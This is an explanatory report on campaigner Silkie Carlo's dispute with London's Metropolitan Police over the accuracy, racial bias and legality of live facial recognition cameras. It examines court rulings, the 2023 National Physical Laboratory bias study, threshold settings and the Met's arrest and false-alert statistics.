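# Silkie Carlo's dispute with UK police over the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition

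## What do Carlo and the police disagree about?

In live facial recognition, cameras film people walking past and software compares each face in real time with a list of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has used it since 2016. Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, has campaigned against that use almost from the start. The Met and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, say the cameras are accurate, have no significant bias and lead to arrests. Carlo says they pick out innocent people and can be biased. She also argues that the police list too many people and scan in too many places, and that the prospect of being scanned keeps people away from protests.

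Carlo and the police disagree partly about facts, such as how often the cameras pick out the wrong person, but some of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed on the facts. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reports that the Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. A person could accept every police figure on errors and still find that excessive, or accept a much worse error rate and still think the arrests justified the scanning.

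Live facial recognition differs from retrospective facial recognition, in which an officer later searches a police image database using a face from a photograph or recording. The Home Office tests the software for each separately, according to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), so a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

### How a deployment works

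Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), describe the Met's procedure in detail in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the case that Carlo and a fellow claimant, Shaun Thompson, lost in April 2026. To deploy the cameras, an officer must first apply in writing to a more senior "authorising officer", who must refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate. The Met's current policy, in force since September 2024, allows the cameras for policing a crime or missing-person hotspot, protecting a public event or a piece of national infrastructure, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places at the location.

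Officers then build the watchlist, the set of images of people they want to find on that deployment. Depending on the purpose, it may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders and missing persons. The lists averaged 15,537 people across 130 Met deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, according to a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public equality regulator, which intervened in the case.

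The software converts every image on the list into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the face. Cameras, usually on a van or another movable mount, cover a stretch of street that the Met calls the zone of recognition. When someone walks through it, the software makes a template of their face and compares it with the templates on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score passes the similarity threshold, which the police set in advance, the system sends officers an alert with the two images side by side. Everyone else's face stays blurred on the operator's screen.

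An alert only suggests a match, and trained officers on the street compare the two images to decide whether it is plausible. Under the policy, officers must not stop someone automatically after an alert, and an alert alone should not be sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person after checking the images. Thompson's case shows how the check can fall short. In February 2024, under an earlier version of the policy, the cameras near London Bridge matched him with his brother. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, and they threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

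If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days. The police can therefore correctly say that nearly everyone who walks past leaves no biometric record. But the courts have held that even this momentary processing interferes with the right to private life, though whether the interference is justified remains open to argument.

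### The threshold

Two photographs of the same person never give quite the same template, because light, angle and age all change the image. Photographs of two strangers who look alike can also give similar templates. The police set a threshold for how similar two templates must be to count as a match, and any threshold will miss some real matches or wrongly match some strangers.

Suppose a wanted man whose photograph on the list is poor scores 0.62 as he walks by. A few minutes later, a passer-by with no police record who resembles somebody else on the list also scores 0.62. A threshold of 0.60 produces a correct alert for the wanted man and a false one for the passer-by, while a threshold of 0.64 produces no alert for either. Because their scores are the same, no threshold can flag only the wanted man. Only better software or better pictures can separate their scores.

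The choice matters because each deployment involves so many comparisons. The 130 deployments that the Commission's statistician studied scanned about 1.7 million people, or some 13,000 each. With a watchlist of 15,500 faces, a deployment of that size involves roughly 200 million comparisons, nearly all of them between different people. With that many comparisons, even very rare chance resemblances will occur. A longer watchlist will also produce more false alerts at the same threshold, because each passer-by is compared with more faces.

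Holgate and Farbey record that the Met kept the threshold at 0.60 from January 2020 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for two weeks that July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. A fall in false alerts after that date may therefore be partly due to the change in threshold, and not only to the software or the officers. The police can count false alerts because an officer looks into each one, but they cannot count the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. Estimating that number takes a controlled test, in which the testers know who was in front of the camera.

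### Carlo and the cameras' defenders

Carlo has run Big Brother Watch since January 2018. Before that, she led policy work on surveillance and technology at Liberty, a larger human rights organisation. She has watched what she calls "countless" London deployments since 2017 and was present when officers stopped Thompson. She was an individual claimant in the High Court case, on the ground that she avoids protests and other events where the cameras are in use.

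Holgate and Farbey saw no reason to doubt that Carlo knows a great deal about how the Met uses the cameras in practice. But they declined to treat her as an expert because she "plainly adopts the role of an advocate", and they ruled most of her first witness statement inadmissible as opinion. It seems fair to make a similar distinction outside court, treating her reports of what she saw at a deployment as first-hand evidence but looking for other support for her views on the software's accuracy or bias.

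Carlo's closest counterpart is Lindsey Chiswick, who took over responsibility for live facial recognition at the Met in November 2019. Chiswick was the force's Director of Intelligence and became its Director of Performance and Insight in November 2024. She also leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, so she speaks for forces outside London too. In her witness statements, she gave the court the Met's account of its bias testing and how it chooses locations. She runs the programme, so she is no more neutral than Carlo, but she has access to data that Carlo lacks.

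Mark Rowley, the Met's Commissioner since September 2022, argued more broadly in June 2026 that policing will fail unless it is allowed to keep up with criminals through technology (*London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, Digital Journal, 2026). He was announcing a shift from vans to static cameras on street furniture in the West End, after a trial in Croydon, south London. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) quotes him calling the cameras "one of the most revolutionary technological advances in policing".

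Ministers of both main parties have taken the police's side. The Conservative Chris Philp was policing minister from October 2022 to July 2024, followed by Labour's Diana Johnson until September 2025, and Sarah Jones has held the post since. In November 2026 Shabana Mahmood, Home Secretary since September 2025, described facial recognition as the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching and promised a law to govern it.

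### The Bridges ruling

That promise addresses a gap in the law, as no Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. The police rely on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, limited by data protection, equality and human rights law and by policies that each force writes for itself. In the leading case on whether this combination of laws and policies is enough, Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of the cameras. He lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 but won on most of his grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

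The appeal judges asked whether South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was "in accordance with the law". In human rights law, this means the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee how officers will use a power, and must keep officers from using it on a whim. This test is separate from proportionality, which weighs a measure's benefit against its intrusion. The force failed on two points, which Holgate and Farbey summarise as the "who" and "where" questions. Its watchlist criteria were clear enough about suspects and people wanted on a warrant, but they also included "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. Its documents had no criteria for where the cameras could go.

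Bridges also won on equality law. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to give proper thought to how their actions may discriminate. The court held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking, either itself or through an independent examiner, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased, but they said they hoped any force planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to find out whether it was. After the ruling, forces could no longer safely rely on a manufacturer's assurance and had a legal reason to commission outside testing. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, completed a study of the Met's system in March 2023.

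The ruling also helped the police, because the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It judged the effect on a person who was not on the watchlist and was not stopped to be negligible, and held that this effect did not become weightier because many other people experienced it too. Carlo's objection to scanning "millions of people" conflicts with that reasoning. One could argue that the court was wrong because a city full of checkpoints may be worse than the sum of its individual scans, but the ruling puts that argument at a disadvantage.

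The Met had moved from trials to full operation in January 2020, seven months before the ruling. In September 2024 it replaced its policy with one that defines hotspots and lists who may go on a watchlist. Carlo credits her lawsuit with that change, but the Met had decided on 14 March 2024 to review the policy, before she and Thompson issued their claim on 24 May. The lawsuit may well have shaped what the review produced, and the Met conceded during the case that parts of the old policy were unclear.

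### What Carlo is asking for

In her statement on the day of the judgment, which Big Brother Watch published, Carlo called for "clear and strict protections" and said that the cameras "should be reserved for the most serious cases". This falls short of the ban that people often say she wants. She did not define which cases would count, but they would presumably include a threat to life and exclude a routine sweep of a shopping street for people who have missed a court date.

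Her organisation has used stronger language. It campaigns under the slogan "Stop Facial Recognition", though it also says it wants strict limits and supports responsible use of new technology in policing. In June 2026, after Rowley's announcement, it urged the Met to halt deployments until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Liberty asked for a similar pause that week. Such a halt would be temporary, so it is not a ban either, and both calls came from organisations, not from Carlo by name.

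The court case was narrower still. Carlo and Thompson argued that the Met's 2024 policy left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where. They accepted that the Met has the legal power to use live facial recognition, and their barrister, Dan Squires, who had also represented Bridges, agreed that it might be justified in some crowded places, such as football stadiums. They did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls the lack of an equality claim a missed opportunity, given how pressing the concern about discrimination is.

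The case Carlo brought does not match the remedy she wants. A win on clarity would have obliged the Met to write tighter rules, but clear rules can still be broad. In the Bridges case, Squires asked for watchlists to be limited to "serious criminals at large", but neither court thought the law required this. He also asked for a rule that police deploy the cameras only where they reasonably suspect, or see a real probability, that the people they want may be there.

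The government has moved some way towards that second request. The law that the Home Office announced in November 2026 would let police use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". Police could easily meet that condition on a busy London street with a list of 15,000 names, whereas Carlo's condition would rule out most of what the Met does now.

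## Did the 2023 National Physical Laboratory study show that the system is unbiased?

The study did not show that the system is unbiased. At the thresholds the Met has used since 2020, the software wrongly matched too few people to determine whether it treats ethnic groups equally. At lower thresholds, where there were enough errors to compare, it wrongly matched Black people far more often than White people. The police tend to quote the study's low error rate, while Carlo's colleagues tend to quote the disparity it found.

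### How the laboratory ran the test

In August 2021 the Met won Home Office research money to test its facial recognition software, and the National Physical Laboratory got the contract at the end of that year. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Tony Mansfield (2023) reports the results for NEC's NeoFace V4 algorithm, which the Met and South Wales Police were using. The Met also supplied the software licence, the custody photographs and some of the volunteers. This made the study less independent than one might like, but the report includes results that are awkward for the police, and engineers at the University of Kent helped to review it.

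The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, plus a group of police cadets aged 12 to 18. In July and August 2022 they walked past police cameras during five real deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past about ten times, for about 4,000 passes in total. The laboratory left the roughly 132,000 members of the public who went by on the same days out of the error counts because it had no way of knowing who they were.

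The volunteers were not on the police's watchlists. The laboratory saved the footage and later replayed it against lists it had made itself. One held about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, split evenly between men and women of Asian, Black and White ethnicity, so any match between a volunteer and that list was a mistake. In a separate run, the laboratory added the volunteers' photographs to see how often the software would find them.

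A watchlist of 178,000 was about 20 times longer than any the police had used. Mansfield wanted it that long to produce more errors to study. He then scaled the error rates down to match watchlists of ordinary length.

Some of the test conditions favoured the software. The weather was bright, the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, and their photographs were at most a day or two old. A wanted person's custody photograph may be years old, so the software would probably find that person less often. The test also excluded the officers who check each alert, so it measured only the software's performance.

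### What the software got right and wrong

At a threshold of 0.60, NEC's default, the software found the volunteers on 89% of passes when their photographs were on the list (the true positive identification rate). When their photographs were not on the list, it wrongly matched them on 12 of the 4,000 passes, a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. For smaller watchlists, this scales down to about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the list and 1 in 60,000 with 1,000. These results are a large improvement on an older version of NEC's software, which found 72% of people in the Met's earlier trials and wrongly matched about 1 in 1,000, with lists of only 2,000 to 4,000.

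The table gives the results against the full list at each threshold. The last three columns show how many volunteers the software wrongly matched at least once.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Asian | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
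| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of passes | | | 26% | 29% | 45% |

(The row for 0.60 uses slightly looser settings for detecting faces than the others. With the same settings as the other rows, the software found 85% of volunteers at 0.60 and wrongly matched six people, two Asian and four Black.)

At a setting of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers, about one in five, against 3 of the 170 White volunteers. Mansfield found this imbalance statistically significant. He found hardly any difference by sex, with 16 women and 17 men wrongly matched. At 0.60 and above, he found no statistically significant difference in false positives by ethnicity, sex or age, and he judged the system "equitable" at those settings.

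He reached the same conclusion about how often the software found people who were on the list. At a threshold of 0.60, it found Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on about 90%. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above his 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. If a difference between groups is not significant, there may be no real difference, or the test may have been too small to detect one. Under Mansfield's criteria, a system counts as equitable in either case, so a small test is easier to pass than a large one.

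White volunteers made 45% of the passes, so if the software wrongly matched Asian and Black people twice as often as White people, a test with seven wrongly matched people would include about two White people on average. The result would be statistically significant only if none of the seven were White. That would happen about one time in eleven, so the test would usually fail to detect a real doubling.

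The result at the 0.60 threshold was seven people, none of them White. If ethnicity made no difference, each would have had a 55% chance of being Asian or Black, and the chance of all seven being Asian or Black would be 0.55 to the power of seven, or about 1.5%. By this rough calculation, the imbalance is statistically significant. Mansfield reports that it is not, but he does not set out his calculation for this threshold.

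The rough calculation singles out White people after the results are known, which makes almost any pattern look more surprising than it is. A difference of one person also changes the figure, which rises to 2.8% with the six people from the other face-detection settings. There are too few cases to settle whether the system is biased, but they point towards bias.

Some of Mansfield's other figures also differ between demographic groups. Using still photographs of the same volunteers, he estimated error rates for a list of 10,000 people with the ethnic mix of the Met's arrests. At a setting of 0.60, which he called equitable, the estimated rate was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women. It was below 1 in 10,000 for White men, White women and Asian women. The first three groups' rates were therefore at least twice the others', though this gap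 too rests on very few matches.

The disparity is also unlikely to stop at 0.60, because raising the threshold changes only which scores lead to an alert, not how the software scores faces. The most likely explanation for the table is that Black volunteers tended to get higher scores against strangers throughout, and that few scores of any kind were high enough to count at 0.60. Mansfield writes that if the settings allow more false alerts, they "are likely to occur disproportionately within Black and Asian ethnicities". A higher threshold still helps because fewer innocent Black people get stopped, even if they remain a disproportionate share of the innocent people stopped.

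### The Met's longer lists and higher threshold

The rate of 1 in 6,000 is for a list of 10,000, but the Met's lists later averaged 15,537. Under Mansfield's scaling rule, a small false positive rate grows in proportion to the length of the list, so a list 1.55 times as long gives roughly 1 in 3,900 at a threshold of 0.60, or about three false alerts in a deployment that scans 13,000 people. This approximation assumes that the longer list has a similar mix of people and equally good pictures. Poor pictures tend to cause more false alerts.

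The present rate should be well below that, because the Met has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, and the laboratory found no false positives in 4,000 passes at that threshold. But they could still occur on the street. As a rule of thumb, if something does not happen in *n* independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For a list of 15,537, that allows a rate of up to about 1 in 15,000.

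The test cannot rule out a much higher rate for Black people alone, because Black volunteers made only about 1,160 of the passes. The same rule gives a ceiling of about 1 in 4,400. Even that ceiling is too low, because each volunteer made ten passes, so the passes were not really independent. In the tests with still photographs, one Black woman scored above 0.64 when compared with a stranger.

The software also missed more people at the higher threshold. It found 79% of the volunteers at 0.64, missing about one pass in five even with fresh photographs. The police cannot fairly claim both the 89% and the absence of false positives, because those results come from different thresholds.

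### What each side made of the study

The police were careful at first. On the day they released the report, the two forces said there were settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance", according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) similarly reported no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity "at the settings the police use". Both statements match what Mansfield wrote. But the laboratory did not show that the system is unbiased, which is what most people would take the factsheet to mean.

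In a statement that Big Brother Watch (2023) published the same day, however, Madeleine Stone, then its legal and policy officer, said the report confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that the police could mitigate through the software's settings. She was right about race at the lower thresholds. The live test does not support her claim about sex, since the software wrongly matched men and women about equally and the small difference in how often it correctly identified them was not statistically significant.

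Stone also said that 1 in 6,000 was "nothing to boast about" when the cameras scan tens of thousands of people a day. On the busiest day of the test, when about 38,000 people walked down Oxford Street, that rate would have meant about six false alerts. Whether six is too many depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged, which the laboratory did not study.

The importance of Stone's point about settings depends on which settings the police use. Mansfield told MPs in May 2023 that the system showed bias against Black people at low thresholds, but that he believed the police did not use them, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The thresholds that the Met gave the High Court support him. None since January 2020 has been below 0.60, so the Met has not used the settings at which the laboratory found significant bias. For more than four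 years, though, it ran the cameras at exactly 0.60, the lowest setting that Mansfield considered equitable and the one at which all seven wrongly matched people were Asian or Black.

In August 2025, shortly before the Met used the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, said the force had a weak basis for its general claims that the system was unbiased. Those claims rested on "just seven false matches", he said, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. Fussey has a stake in the dispute, since he co-wrote a 2019 review of the Met's trials and the force disputed many of its findings.

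Fussey is right on the main point, apart from the detail that there were 12 false matches, involving seven people. A comparison between ethnic groups depends on how many different people walked past, and only 111 of them were Black. The test was therefore small for this purpose, even though 4,000 passes against 178,000 photographs amount to some 700 million comparisons. Fussey was wrong to say that the study had not assessed false matches at 0.64. It had, and there were none.

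At the time, the Met called the cameras "reliable and effective" and cited arrests and a low rate of false alerts in real deployments. A low overall rate does not refute Fussey's criticism, because the few errors could still fall mostly on one group.

Carlo has left most of this argument to others. Her general claim that the technology can be biased is more modest than Stone's, and the study's results at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58 are enough to support it. She did not press the claim in the High Court. Holgate and Farbey record no challenge to the study's methods or conclusions, and their summary of Carlo's evidence does not mention it.

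No one referred the judges to the text of the report. They relied on a witness statement from Chiswick, who said it found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and they noted that nobody had contradicted her. The claimants had not brought an equality claim, so the judges had no reason to look further. The judgment therefore does not independently support the police's reading.

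### The laboratory's later tests

The laboratory has since used the same footage and photographs to test other companies' software, including Corsight's live system, Apollo 4. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, Apollo 4 produced seven false alerts from three people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that this is "too low to reveal demographic variation", though the laboratory still called the system equitable at that threshold. The same caution about small numbers would have suited the 2023 report. At a threshold of 50, with 21 false alerts, the differences between groups were significant: the false positive rate was 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for White volunteers.

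Corsight's software is also an example of how a "not significant" difference can turn out to matter. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found that Apollo 4 recognised Black volunteers on 91% of passes and White volunteers on 88%, a difference that was not significant. The same month, a Cambridge University study of the Corsight system that Essex Police uses found that it was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others, according to Computer Weekly. The difference was in the same direction in both tests, though they took place under different conditions and may not have measured quite the same thing.

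The other test covered Cognitec software, which police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, at a threshold of 0.8, the software's false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. For Black women it was 9.9%. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told her office earlier.

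Neither result shows how the Met's live system behaves. The Cognitec test used still photographs instead of video, and each company's software scores faces in its own way. The laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so a score of 0.8 from Cognitec is not equivalent to 0.8 from NEC. Essex Police seems to have missed this. Big Brother Watch noticed that the force planned to run its Corsight system at "0.6 or above", a figure taken from the NEC test, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. The results for the three products are not independent confirmations of bias against Black people, because the laboratory tested them all on the same 400 or so volunteers.

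The Cognitec case is relevant to Stone's complaint that settings only mitigate bias. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for database searches, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Met, by contrast, has raised the threshold on its live cameras, but it chose to do so and could lower it again, since the court that first heard the Bridges case thought the legal rules did not need to specify a setting.

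## What do the police's arrest and error figures show?

False alerts are now rare, at about one for every 270,000 faces the Met scanned in 2026, and the cameras lead to well over a thousand arrests a year. The figures do not show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway. They also do not show whether the software is biased, although eight of the ten people it wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black.

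### Errors per alert and errors per face

In January 2020, when the Met announced that it would move from trials to regular use, Carlo told Sky News that an independent review had found its facial recognition "81% inaccurate". The Met's senior technologist, Johanna Morley, said that only one face in every 1,000 set off a false alert. Adams reports both figures in *Met Police to Deploy ‘81% Inaccurate’ Live Facial Recognition Tech*. They can both be correct, because Carlo counted errors as a share of alerts and Morley counted them as a share of faces.

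Carlo's 81% figure comes from Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). The Met gave the two researchers access to six of its trials. The software made 42 matches, and Davies (2019) reports that only eight were correct with "absolute confidence". The other 34 make up the 81%. Officers rejected 16 of the 42, according to the Enfield Independent. The 81% includes every unverified match, whether or not it was wrong, so it is the highest the error rate could have been.

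Carlo and Morley could both have been right about the same cameras, because false alerts can be measured as a share of all alerts or of all faces scanned. The first measure is useful for judging how far an officer can trust an alert, and the second for judging how likely a passer-by is to be flagged by mistake. Suppose 100,000 people walk past and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, or 100 people. If it also correctly flags 23 wanted people, 81% of the 123 alerts are wrong.

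The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people walk by. If none do, every alert is false, however good the software is. The share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert avoids that problem, but it makes almost any system look good, because most passers-by look like nobody on the list.

Carlo's figure fairly described the alerts at the time, though "81% inaccurate" could easily suggest that the software misjudged four faces in five. The figure is now badly out of date. According to SE Londoner, the Met's deployment records show that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

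### False alerts since 2024

In their High Court judgment, Holgate and Farbey set out more recent figures, which one of the Met's barristers had summarised at the court's request. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. At those rates, 100,000 faces would produce about 142 alerts, three of them false.

From 11 September to the end of 2024, none of the 453 alerts was false. At the earlier rate, nine or ten would have been false, so the improvement was almost certainly not due to chance. It came after the Met decided to raise the similarity threshold that July.

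From 1 January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and officers had no contact with the person in four of those cases. Rowley gave the same total for all of 2025 in a statement that the Metropolitan Police published after the judgment, so either there were no false alerts after 10 October or he was using the earlier count. At the early-2024 rate, the 4.2 million faces that Big Brother Watch says the Met scanned in 2025 would have produced about 126 false alerts.

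The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026. Together they scanned about 4.6 million faces and produced about 2,900 alerts, 17 of them false.

| Period | False share of alerts | Faces scanned per false alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials, 2018–19 | up to 81% | about 1,000 (Morley's figure) |
| January to 10 September 2024 | 2.1% | 33,435 |
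| September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.5% | about 300,000 |
| 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 0.6% | about 270,000 |

The 2026 total depends on how the Met counts doubtful cases. The Met lists about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed" and leaves them out of its false alert rate. Most are probably correct, since nearly all the confirmed ones are. If all of them were wrong, 2.3% of the year's alerts would be false. Carlo's 81% figure includes unverified matches as errors, while the Met counts them as successes.

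### The ethnicity of people wrongly flagged

The Met's latest annual report on the cameras, from October 2025, covers the year to September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers arrested none of the ten; they did not stop four, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

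Eight of the ten were Black, as BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The sample is small, but whether the imbalance is statistically significant depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. About one Londoner in seven is Black, though the share is probably higher at many of the places where the Met puts its cameras. If three in ten of the people scanned were Black, and everyone were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, eight or more of the ten people wrongly flagged would be Black only about one time in 600. If half were Black, that would happen about one time in 18. So the Met's statement holds, at the usual 5% level, only if roughly half or more of the people it scanned were Black, which seems high for deployments across London.

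A significant imbalance would still not prove that the software was at fault. Facial recognition tends to give higher similarity scores to two strangers of the same ethnicity than to two of different ethnicities. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, each Black passer-by is compared with more faces that could resemble theirs. Even software that treated every group alike would then wrongly flag more Black people.

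The ten cases are therefore good evidence that false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people that year, but there are too few to separate the effects of the software, the watchlist and the choice of streets. The software remains a plausible cause, because the National Physical Laboratory found a bias in the same direction at lower thresholds. The ethnicity of the 17 people flagged since then would have helped, but the Met's 2026 deployment list does not include it.

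Big Brother Watch (2025) replied to the annual report through its legal and policy officer, Jasleen Chaggar. She objected mainly to the scale of the scanning, which a lower error rate would not reduce. She said scanning on that scale risked making London "feel like an open prison".

### What the arrests show

The Met made 962 arrests from 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts in the year the annual report covers (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspects in rape, strangulation and domestic abuse cases. The Met had made more than 1,400 arrests since it began using the cameras, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of those people.

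That is a high proportion, but it is a weak test of the cameras' value. People who are charged may not be convicted, and an arrest that leads to no charge was not necessarily a mistake, because officers may take someone wanted on a court warrant straight back to court without a new charge.

Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* divides the arrests into 549 people wanted by the courts, 347 wanted by the Met and 85 others. (These add up to 981, so some people presumably belong to more than one group.) The categories do not distinguish someone the courts want for rape from someone they want for missing a hearing about a minor theft. Outsiders cannot work this out from the Met's deployment lists either, because the Met does not record the type of crime on them.

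Chaggar disputed that the police were using the cameras to find "serious wanted criminals". Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest, which partly supports her. But some people are on the list so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. The other 27 stops were not errors, but that does not settle whether such checks justified scanning a carnival.

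The Met counts any arrest that follows an alert as a result of the cameras, even if police could have made it without them. One man arrested at that carnival had been wanted since October 2015 for harassing a woman. Ordinary policing had failed to find him for nearly ten years, so it is reasonable to credit the cameras. In another of the Met's examples, from Lewisham in July 2025, an alert led officers to a sex offender under a court order restricting his internet use. They found a banned private browsing app on his phone, and he went to prison for 20 months. But registered sex offenders must tell the police where they live, so officers could have checked it at his home.

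Most arrests probably fall somewhere between these two cases. To find out how much the cameras add, the Met would have to send similar teams of officers to similar places, some with cameras and some without, and compare how many wanted people each group arrests. It already has a map it could use for this comparison. Chiswick told the High Court that the force divides London into fixed hexagons, 400 metres across, partly to judge how well its tactics work over time.

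The comparison would also need to include costs. Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the Met needs cost figures to prove its claim that the cameras do more for public safety than policing without them. She wants the Met to stop using the cameras altogether, but her point about costs does not depend on that.

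A railway trial by the British Transport Police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The Met scanned a similar number of people in Croydon and made 173 arrests. Much of the difference must depend on who is on the watchlist and who passes the cameras.

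### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings in Croydon instead of the usual van. More than 470,000 people walked past them. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, went to prison for two years.

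The figure of one arrest every 35 minutes counts only the time the cameras were running and leaves out the hours worked by each officer on the street and at the screens. It is still a high rate, and officers on an ordinary patrol would probably come across wanted people less often. The figure is the best evidence in the pilot that the cameras help police find people.

The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is much weaker. The Metropolitan Police says crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were down 21%. With 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes, the cameras scanned for about 100 hours, or a little over 2% of the six months. They could still have had a wider effect if the people arrested would have gone on to commit many offences, or if others stayed away. But crime may also have fallen for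 other reasons, and the Met's comparison with the previous year cannot separate those from the effect of the cameras. A comparison with similar town centres without cameras would have been more informative.

In the year before the pilot, the Met was already deploying its facial recognition vans in Croydon more than in most places. The pilot therefore compares more use of the cameras with less, and it had no period in which the same officers worked without them.

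### Shaun Thompson's stop

Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner in his late thirties, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024, he walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. They wrongly matched him with his brother and led officers to him. His brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for breach of bail. The brother was on bail over an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

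Although the officers doubted the match, they made Thompson prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. SE Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes and demanded fingerprints even though he had already shown them several identity documents. Holgate and Farbey write that a copy of his passport photograph on his phone confirmed his identity, and that the officers let the matter drop after checking police records about his brother. Holgate and Farbey do not say how long the stop lasted or how soon he showed the officers the photograph.

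Thompson originally claimed that the stop breached his right to private life because the Met's policy was too vague about watchlists and locations. In December 2024 he withdrew that part of the case under an agreed order, and the Met agreed to pay him a settlement. The judgment does not give the amount. No court has therefore ruled on whether the stop was lawful, and the payment does not establish that it was unlawful. The lawsuit he and Carlo lost in 2026 concerned the policy that replaced the old one.

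A count of people arrested after false alerts would not include Thompson, because the officers only threatened to arrest him. His case also shows the limits of a higher threshold, because brothers can look very much alike, and the judges record that the system had found a high level of similarity.

His case also differs from wrongful arrests that follow retrospective searches. SC Media reports that in June 2026 Big Brother Watch cited a man whom police had wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match, but SC Media does not say whether the search was live or retrospective. If it was retrospective, the arrest is serious but does not contradict the Met's figures for its live cameras.

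### More cameras and more mistakes

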